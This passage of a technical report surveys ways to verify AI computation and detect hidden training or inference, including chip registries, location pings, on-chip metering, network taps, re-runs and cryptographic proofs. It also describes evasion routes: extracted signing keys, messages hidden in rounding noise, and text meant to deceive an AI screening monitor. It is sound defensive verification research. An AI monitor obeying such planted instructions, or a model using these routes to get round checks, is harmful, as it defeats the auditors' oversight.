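Gloria Z lists tightly bounding unknown computation among the problems with no settled design. In April 2026, Ansari rated most of the candidate remedies on a four-point scale. A remedy is rated "currently deployable" if working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" if only engineering remains, "requires R&D" if the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it.

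| Remedy | Where it could find hidden work | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Undeclared sites | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Undeclared sites | Near-term |
| Physical inspection | Other machines in the building | Currently deployable |
| TEE attestation of AI workloads | Other machines in the building | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | The same machine | Requires R&D |
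| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | The same machine | Requires R&D |
| Power readings | Undeclared sites; large loads in a known building | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for recognising AI work |
| Workload classifiers | Undeclared training on known machines | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it doesn't |

### Counting and locating chips

A registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. The auditor can then subtract:

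missing chips = chips delivered − chips destroyed, resold or found at declared sites

If the registry shows that a company received 10,500 GPUs and inspectors find 10,000, the missing 500 could perform 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Registries are feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023, but warns that this concentration may not last. A registry also misses chips sold before it began, unless somebody goes back and counts them.

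Location checks can show whether a registered chip has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the reply came from at most 600 kilometres away. It can't have come from Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a congested network could also cause the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

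The method locates whatever holds the signing key, so an operator that extracted the key could answer from a laptop in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere.

### Location checks in law and in NVIDIA's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling of AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Location signals would qualify, and so would periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the audits need not be unannounced, so a customer could prepare for them.

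Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists "company attestations", meaning companies' own statements, among the options.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that location signals were also the cheapest option.

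By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would do little to help an auditor examining an American developer's domestic data centres.

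NVIDIA already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025 as optional software that customers could install to monitor their GPUs. An NVIDIA official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in early November 2026 NVIDIA began requiring the tool for Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status. At that point, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

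On 30 November NVIDIA announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes the company as saying that customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a deadline or the exact method for confirming locations in an audit, so outsiders cannot yet judge how hard the check would be to fool.

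### What a confirmed location shows about use

A confirmed location shows that a chip, or someone with its key, replied from within a certain distance. It doesn't identify the person using the chip or the program running on it. As TecnoAndroid points out, a company can use chips in another country without importing any hardware. US rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, are meant to prevent this.

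If all 10,000 GPUs in Gloria Z's example responded from the declared building, the auditor would know that the operator had not moved them to a secret site, but any of them could still be running an unrecorded job. If one stopped responding, it might have failed, or the operator might have moved it, switched it off or disconnected it from the network. Someone would have to visit the site to find out.

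### A record from every machine

Inside a known building, the auditor can send a nonce to every registered chip and investigate those that don't return a signed record. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already does part of this. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to the company's verification service, daily or on demand. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

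These checks cover only the GPU's configuration, so a GPU that trained a secret model overnight would still pass. The operator also installs the program, so a server without it leaves no record, and the auditor would need a separate list of chips to notice the missing server.

To learn what each GPU was doing, the auditor would need a record from the confidential virtual machine that controlled it. Ansari's "requires R&D" rating for this kind of attestation relies partly on an earlier paper's finding that GPUs' confidential mode could not yet handle jobs spread over several GPUs. That limit may be out of date for a single server, since Intel's verification service now accepts records from up to eight GPUs in one request. But frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and Fleet Intelligence's daily checks do not show that anyone can attest such a run as a whole.

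Even if the auditor had a record from every declared virtual machine, an undeclared one could be running on the same server. The auditor could also ask for a measured-boot record of the host, and approve only a hypervisor that gives every GPU to a monitored virtual machine. The auditor would then have to trust the hypervisor, so somebody would have to review its code, and a flaw in that code could still allow unrecorded computation.

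### Counting operations on the chip

A counter inside the GPU avoids this problem because it counts all the work the chip does, whichever virtual machine requested it. The auditor compares the total with the declared jobs:

unrecorded operations = operations counted − operations in declared jobs

At 40 per cent utilisation, a GPU in Gloria Z's example performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If its declared jobs account for 3.42 × 10¹⁹, there is a gap of about 1.2 per cent. A hidden job could explain the gap, but so could an error in estimating the declared jobs' operations. An auditor therefore can't identify a hidden job that uses 1 per cent of the operations unless those estimates are accurate to well under 1 per cent. Overstated declarations could also hide the gap.

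The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Adapting them would be the cheapest form of metering, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because the counters are designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. Gloria Z adds that attackers have used performance counters to extract secrets from TEEs, so giving an auditor detailed readings could expose the data the TEE is supposed to protect.

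Another design puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the block stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. This limits hidden work even if every declaration is false, because the allowances cap the chip's total work. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for the necessary defences against tampering.

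FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) uses a single "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. The processor could count operations without double-counting and sign a statement that the chip did not perform a certain kind of work. If it detected an intrusion, it would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip.

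One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the whole scheme. Nobody has published how much the scheme would slow the chip down. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Metering built into new chips would not cover the chips already in data centres, which could remain in use for years.

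### Power and network readings

Data centres already have power meters, which measure all the machines connected to them, whether or not those machines send records. The training of the language model BLOOM is an example of what an auditor would be looking for. It took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, more than half of the strict treaty threshold, and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

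If each of the 10,000 GPUs accounts for 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the data centre draws 10 megawatts. A hidden run like BLOOM's would add 1.5 per cent, which ordinary changes in customer demand could easily mask. Power readings are more useful for finding an entire undeclared data centre, and infrared images can help because the building gives off heat. Even then, high consumption could come from climate simulations or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and recommends measuring the rate before regulators base decisions on the method.

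Combining power with other signals works better. Training has a recognisable pattern of network traffic, which classifiers (programs that sort jobs by type) can use along with power, processor activity and memory use. Classifiers trained on data including records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

Even with that accuracy, most of the classifier's flags could be wrong if secret training is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs that the operator describes as something other than training, and 100 of them are secretly training. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 of the 100 and also 495 jobs that are not training, so only about one flag in six is correct.

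The accuracy figure also comes from settings where nobody was trying to hide, and Ansari reports no systematic test against operators who disguise their jobs. An operator could try to hide a run by having its chips communicate less often. The chips training the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which leaves much less of a network pattern to find. An operator could also split a run between cloud providers. In theory, BLOOM's training could have been split into 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each, and no provider would have seen the total.

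If a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's bills give another count of the hours each chip ran. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable. They are good evidence because the developer doesn't write them, but they don't exist for a data centre the developer owns.

### Testing what is in a GPU's memory

Gloria Z suggests a different kind of check, a memory-residency challenge. The auditor gives a GPU a calculation that requires the approved model's weights and sets a deadline too short for the GPU to fetch them from elsewhere. Suppose the GPU's memory supplies 3,000 gigabytes a second, while the connection to the rest of the server carries 60. A calculation that needs 6 gigabytes of weights would take about 2 milliseconds if they were already in the GPU's memory, and at least 100 milliseconds if the GPU had to fetch them.

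If the approved model occupies 70 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes, a quick answer to the auditor's challenge means that at most 10 gigabytes were available for anything else at that moment. To load a large hidden model, the operator would have to remove part of the approved one without knowing when the next challenge was due. If the operator did this on all 10,000 GPUs for 14 minutes a day, and the auditor challenged each GPU once a day at a random time, about 100 challenges a day would arrive while part of the approved model was missing. Faults would also cause some failures, so the auditor would need to know the normal failure rate.

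Gloria Z presents this as an example of what might work and cites no tests of it. It is not among the 20 mechanisms that Ansari rates. The challenge limits the memory available for hidden work but not the number of operations, so a small hidden model that fits in the spare 10 gigabytes could run all day without causing a failure.

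## Checking the computation itself

Premise 5 also requires the records to be true. Even if an auditor had accounted for every GPU and every job, a record of the output a given input produced could still be false.

Suppose the approved program doubles a number, and a signed record contains the program's measurement, the input 21 and the output 43. The signature is valid, but anyone who doubles 21 can see that the output is wrong. If f is the program, x the input and y the output, the difference is this:

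what the signature shows: someone with a certified key signed the measurement of f, together with x and y

what the auditor wants to know: y = f(x)

The second statement follows from the first only if the key is still inside the chip, and the chip and all the measured software work correctly. The auditor can avoid relying on these conditions by running f on x again and comparing the result with y (recomputation). Alternatively, the operator can supply a cryptographic proof, which the auditor can check quickly and which nobody could practically produce if y were not equal to f(x).

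Both methods establish a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what the operator's machines did. The auditor therefore still needs evidence that x and y were the actual input and output of those machines.

### Cankaya's commit-and-challenge design

The working paper in which Cankaya argues against relying on a shared chip gets this evidence from the data centre's network cables. The operator's machines are in units of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and each unit may communicate with the outside only through a monitored link. An audit then goes as follows:

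1. A network tap, a simple device on the link, copies all the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets. It does not interpret the traffic.
2. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both the operator and the auditor. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else. The traffic itself never leaves the building.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
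4. Days or months later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching traffic, and the details needed for a re-run, into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
5. At least three separate computers do the checking. The operator trusts one, the auditor another and a third party the last. Each compares the traffic with the hashes, runs the model again and checks whether the model and its use were permitted.
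6. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the building only if they agree, and if nothing is wrong it may contain no more than the hashes that the auditor picked.

Each party needs fast hardware for step 5, and fast hardware is hard to secure. Cankaya therefore has a small trusted computer send the inputs, but not the operator's claimed output, to an untrusted GPU. A compromised GPU can't simply repeat the claimed output, because it never receives it.

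The design improves on an operator's own log because the tap hashes everything that crosses the link, including traffic the operator would prefer to leave out. If a hidden job sent its results over the link, the operator would have to account for that traffic in the manifest. But a job could keep its results inside the unit, or send them out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes memory challenges and resource accounting to counter jobs that stay inside the unit, and shielding and jamming to counter the other channels. The aim is to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, since blocking them completely is much harder.

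Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya doesn't yet know how much of a real data centre's traffic a re-run could account for, because much of it is unrelated to AI models. Training is harder to monitor than serving customers, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data. Monitoring it would require either a unit as large as the whole training cluster or taps that can handle much faster links.

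### What a failed challenge says about intent

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a challenge can fail:

| What happens | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't supply the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match the hash | The operator has failed the challenge outright | Whether it destroyed or altered the data deliberately or lost them in a disk failure |
| The re-run gives a different output | The operator's description of the job was false, or something malfunctioned | Whether the operator ran a forbidden job, listed the wrong software version by mistake or had a hardware fault |
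| The trusted computers disagree with each other | At least one of them is faulty, compromised or programmed differently | Whether the operator did anything wrong, and whether one side caused the disagreement on purpose |

It makes sense to treat missing data as a failure whatever the cause, because otherwise an operator could delete the most incriminating records and claim that the disks had failed. The other two cases need an investigation.

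A disagreement between the trusted computers is the weakest evidence against the operator, and either side could cause one deliberately. The operator could program its computer to block a damaging verdict by disagreeing with it. The auditor could program its computer to fail in order to signal one bit of secret information. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before anyone becomes suspicious.

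### How many samples are enough?

If a share f of the committed records are violations and the auditor re-runs n records chosen at random, then:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of the records contain violations, each record the auditor samples has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none. The chance that 3,000 sampled records all contain none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

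| Samples | 1% of records are violations | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor needs about 3,000 samples whether the operator has a million records or a billion, because the total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling therefore takes little work even for large data centres. However, it is unlikely to catch rare violations. If only one of a million answers broke the rule, 3,000 samples would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

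The formula holds only if the violations are among the committed records and a re-run would expose them. If the forbidden job ran on a server without a tap, the probability of detecting it is zero for any number of samples. If a re-run exposes only half of the violations, the probability of detection with 3,000 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The formula also assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the auditor will pick.

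Hardware errors and bugs can make honest records fail their re-runs. If this happens to one honest record in 10,000, an audit of 3,000 samples has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and an auditor who ran one every day would get a false alarm every few days. The auditor could wait for three failures in one audit before investigating. An honest operator would then face an investigation after about 0.4 per cent of audits, but each audit would have only about a 64 per cent chance of catching an operator with violations in 0.1 per cent of its records.

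Repeating a failed re-run helps locate the fault. If the second attempt succeeds, the error was probably in the auditing computers. If every attempt fails in the same way, the error is in the operator's record, although a single hardware error in the original computation would produce the same result. A pattern across many failures is better evidence of intent. Random faults should be scattered across customers and times of day, whereas a secretly substituted model might affect only one group of customers or the busiest hours.

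### Why an honest re-run can give a different output

All of this assumes that the same program and input give the same output, and on GPUs they often don't. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

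A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits them differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests it is processing together. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The type of GPU and the software version also affect the answer.

The differences start out tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token influences the next. If rounding changes one token, the rest of the answer can be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

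This gives a dishonest operator an excuse for any mismatch. The operator could even hide messages in small variations that look like rounding. An auditor who tolerates such variations can limit the size of these messages but not rule them out.

### Fixing the order of the additions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that performs the additions in the same order on every GPU. This slows the computation because the GPU can do less in parallel. On an NVIDIA A100, a version of Llama with 1 billion weights took 58 per cent longer to run and 67 per cent longer to train. A version with 8 billion weights took 98 per cent longer to run. On an older and smaller GPU, training the 1-billion-weight model took 374 per cent longer. RepOps works only on single GPUs and with 32-bit numbers. Developers train large models on many GPUs and usually with fewer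 bits, so these figures are weak evidence of how much RepOps would slow a frontier model.

Verde uses this library to settle disputes about long computations. Two companies run the same job and save hashes of the model at intervals. If their final results differ, a referee looks for the first point where they diverged. For a training run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, the referee first narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The companies repeat those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, and another round narrows it to one. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which they disagree and repeats only that operation.

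The referee needs very little computing power, but at least one of the companies has to be honest. If both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. For an audit, a second company would have to repeat the operator's entire job, which at least doubles the computation and gives that company access to the weights and data. Cankaya's random samples require much less computation and stay on site.

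Later systems try to reduce the loss of speed. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks it using a fixed order of operations and goes back if the two results differ. *EigenAI* (2026) also requires identical bits, on the grounds that a single differing bit would make honest disagreement look dishonest. DeepSeek reports that its V4 models use software whose results don't depend on batch size, with little loss of speed.

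### Recording the order instead

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness isn't random. In tests on several types of NVIDIA GPU, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit if the conditions were the same. The exceptions came from a few programs that let parallel parts of a sum arrive in any order, which has become rare in software for running models. An operator can therefore work at full speed if it records five things:

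- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the version that customers get
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types. It reproduced the attention part of a model with 4 billion weights, with no differences among 71 million intermediate values.

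Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, or at least ten times as many with the extra computation needed to imitate the GPU. For a large data centre, 30 or 40 processors would be a trivial expense. But the estimate is for a model 25 times the size of the one tested, and the program doesn't yet handle the "mixture of experts" design that most frontier models use. The experiments did not cover training or chips from other manufacturers.

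Rounding can also be evidence of undeclared work. If an operator reports a batch of eight requests but the rounding fits a batch of nine, the operator may have added an undeclared request. This evidence is not always available. In Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference to the results when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and at other times neighbouring batch sizes gave the same result. Software that removes the effect of batch size also removes this evidence, so a regulator might prefer operators not to use it.

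### Accepting small differences

An auditor who lacks these details can check whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) does this with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each token. Once every 32 tokens, the operator saves a compressed 258-byte record of the 128 largest activations. The auditor then runs the model over the finished text and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones.

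In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs and software disagreed on at most 28 of the 128 values by one measure. When somebody had secretly changed the prompt, at least 67 disagreed. With a limit of 38, the method made no mistakes. The researchers chose their limits after examining some of the same results, so this perfect score probably slightly overstates the method's accuracy. They expect small changes to a prompt or slight retraining of a model to be much harder to detect.

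The method has worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it to train a model with the help of untrusted computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one by one. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work and did not know which pieces would be checked.

That speed difference also creates a loophole. An operator could write an answer with a cheaper model, then run the approved model over it once and save genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such records show only that the activations match the text, not that the approved model wrote it. The operator could save money this way, since by their figures reading is often three to five times as efficient as writing, although they say the gain is small because the operator still has to run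 the approved model.

Their own main method, Token-DiFR, closes this loophole by checking the choice of each token. A model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed that generated the random numbers can repeat the choice. Suppose the auditor's totals are 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 3.20 for "fish". If the operator's token is "dog", it falls 0.01 short of the highest total, which could easily be due to rounding, but "fish" falls 4.11 short, which is too much for rounding to explain. The operator must not be free to choose the seed, or it could try many and keep the answer it liked best.

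More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. By averaging the gaps, Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether an operator had quantised the model to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the standard score failed to detect an increase in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest operators might be using different GPUs. Using the same GPU as the operator solved this problem.

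Someone also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest operator. Karvonen and colleagues left one common software package out of their main baseline for this model because its results differed as much as those of a mildly compressed model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tries to make the baseline less arbitrary by measuring how far an answer is from an ideal run without the usual rounding. Either way, a regulator would have to limit how much difference is allowed, and an operator could cheat within that limit.

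### Proofs that nobody has to re-run

In a cryptographic proof, the operator does the extra work, and the auditor's check can be much shorter than the computation. For example, suppose an operator claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 5x + 7 for every x. The auditor picks x = 10 at random and gets 156 on the left and 157 on the right, so the claim is false. Two different quadratic expressions can agree for at most two values of x, so if the auditor picks from a billion values, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems turn a model's calculations into very large equations and test them at random points in a similar way.

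A zero-knowledge proof also hides the private values. The operator publishes a commitment to its weights and proves, without revealing them, that a model with those weights gives output y for input x. According to Cankaya, the standard systems still reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

The best-known system for language models is zkLLM, from 2024. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests another system, DeepProve, on ordinary processors. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) gives the newest figures. The reported times aren't directly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ.

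| System | Weights in the model | Tokens | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported by Cankaya | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | Three sizes of GPT-2, all under 1 billion | 16 | 104, 222 and 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 to 13 billion | 512 | 15.7 to 130.6 seconds |

Ong and colleagues are far more pessimistic about zkLLM. They list the 803 seconds as the time needed to check a proof, and calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. Both the checking time and the estimate in days seem to be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues, like Cankaya, treat the 803 seconds as the time to make a proof, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that for a 7-billion-weight model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof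 and 2.36 seconds to check it. The estimate in days also assumes a separate proof for each token, but one proof can cover a pass over the entire finished text.

Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it, which rules out proving every answer. Proving a random sample is feasible. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a model with 13 billion weights. Another 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them succeeded, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false.

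Cankaya assumes that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. The zkLLMPoT figures fit that assumption, since the time was 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger, but they only cover models with up to 13 billion weights.

These systems also calculate with whole numbers, whereas GPUs round fractions, so the proof covers a slightly different version of the model from the one that answered the customer. The two versions are almost equally good at predicting text, but their outputs may differ. Proving the computation with the GPU's own rounding would solve this, but nobody has yet worked out how to do it efficiently.

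Some newer methods save time by proving less or by dividing up the work:

- *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer of the model. Many machines can work on these at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the total work.
- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the whole computation but proves only a sample of it, for models of up to 70 billion weights. As it acknowledges, the unproved parts can contain false results. If an operator falsified one part out of 80 and the auditor checked 8, the chance of catching it would be 10 per cent.
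- The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* checks a path through the model's activations. The auditor needs about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals some of the weights.

### Proofs of training

Researchers first tried to verify training without heavy cryptography. In proof-of-learning, from 2021, the developer saved copies of the model during training, and the auditor repeated the stretches in which the weights changed most. In proof-of-training-data, a few years later, the auditor tested each saved copy for signs of the data the developer claimed to have used at that stage. This worked because models tend to memorise the data they were just trained on.

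Neither method offered a firm guarantee. In 2023 the researchers who had proposed proof-of-learning published practical attacks on it. Arun and colleagues now consider both methods suitable, at best, for low-value work. Verde still saves and hashes copies of the model, but it uses an exact search instead of guessing which stretches are suspicious.

Full cryptographic proofs of training are still extremely slow to produce. Arun and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving a single training step of a network with 125 million weights took about 15 minutes. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. The much shorter times in zkLLMPoT are for proving a single forward pass, in which a model processes a text once, rather than an entire training run.

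### Inputs and purposes

Even a perfect proof that y = f(x) doesn't show that x is accurate or was obtained legitimately. A developer could feed stolen or mislabelled data into an approved training program, and a re-run would give exactly the recorded weights. If a user tells a model that a question about viruses is for a vaccine project, a re-run will confirm that the model gave the recorded answer, but not that the project exists.

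Cankaya regards the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. The re-run succeeds, so detection depends on screening the text afterwards, possibly with another AI model. The text may contain instructions written to deceive that model. Because the operator keeps the traffic, auditors could screen old records again with better software, which should discourage attempts to fool the current version.

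| | Signed record | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it shows** | Someone with a certified key signed these measurements and, with output binding, the hash of this output | The stated program and input give this output, exactly or within a chosen limit | The committed model gives this output, usually in a whole-number version |
| **Who must be trusted** | The chip maker, whoever guards the hardware, and the authors and reviewers of the measured software | Whoever does the re-run; for Verde, at least one of the companies; for Cankaya's design, each side's own computer and the guards on the site | The mathematics, and whoever wrote the proof system and the checking software |
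| **What it costs** | About 30 to 100 milliseconds per signed answer in prototypes, plus suitable chips | One extra run per sample, often much faster than the original; 58% to 98% more time for RepOps to run Llama on an A100 | Seconds to minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights; far more for training |
| **What remains unknown** | Whether the output is correct if the chip or software is not sound; work without a record; whether the inputs are true; the purpose of the use | Work outside the committed records; the cause of a mismatch; whether the inputs are true; the purpose of the use | Work that nobody committed to; differences from the GPU's real output; whether the inputs are true; the purpose of the use |
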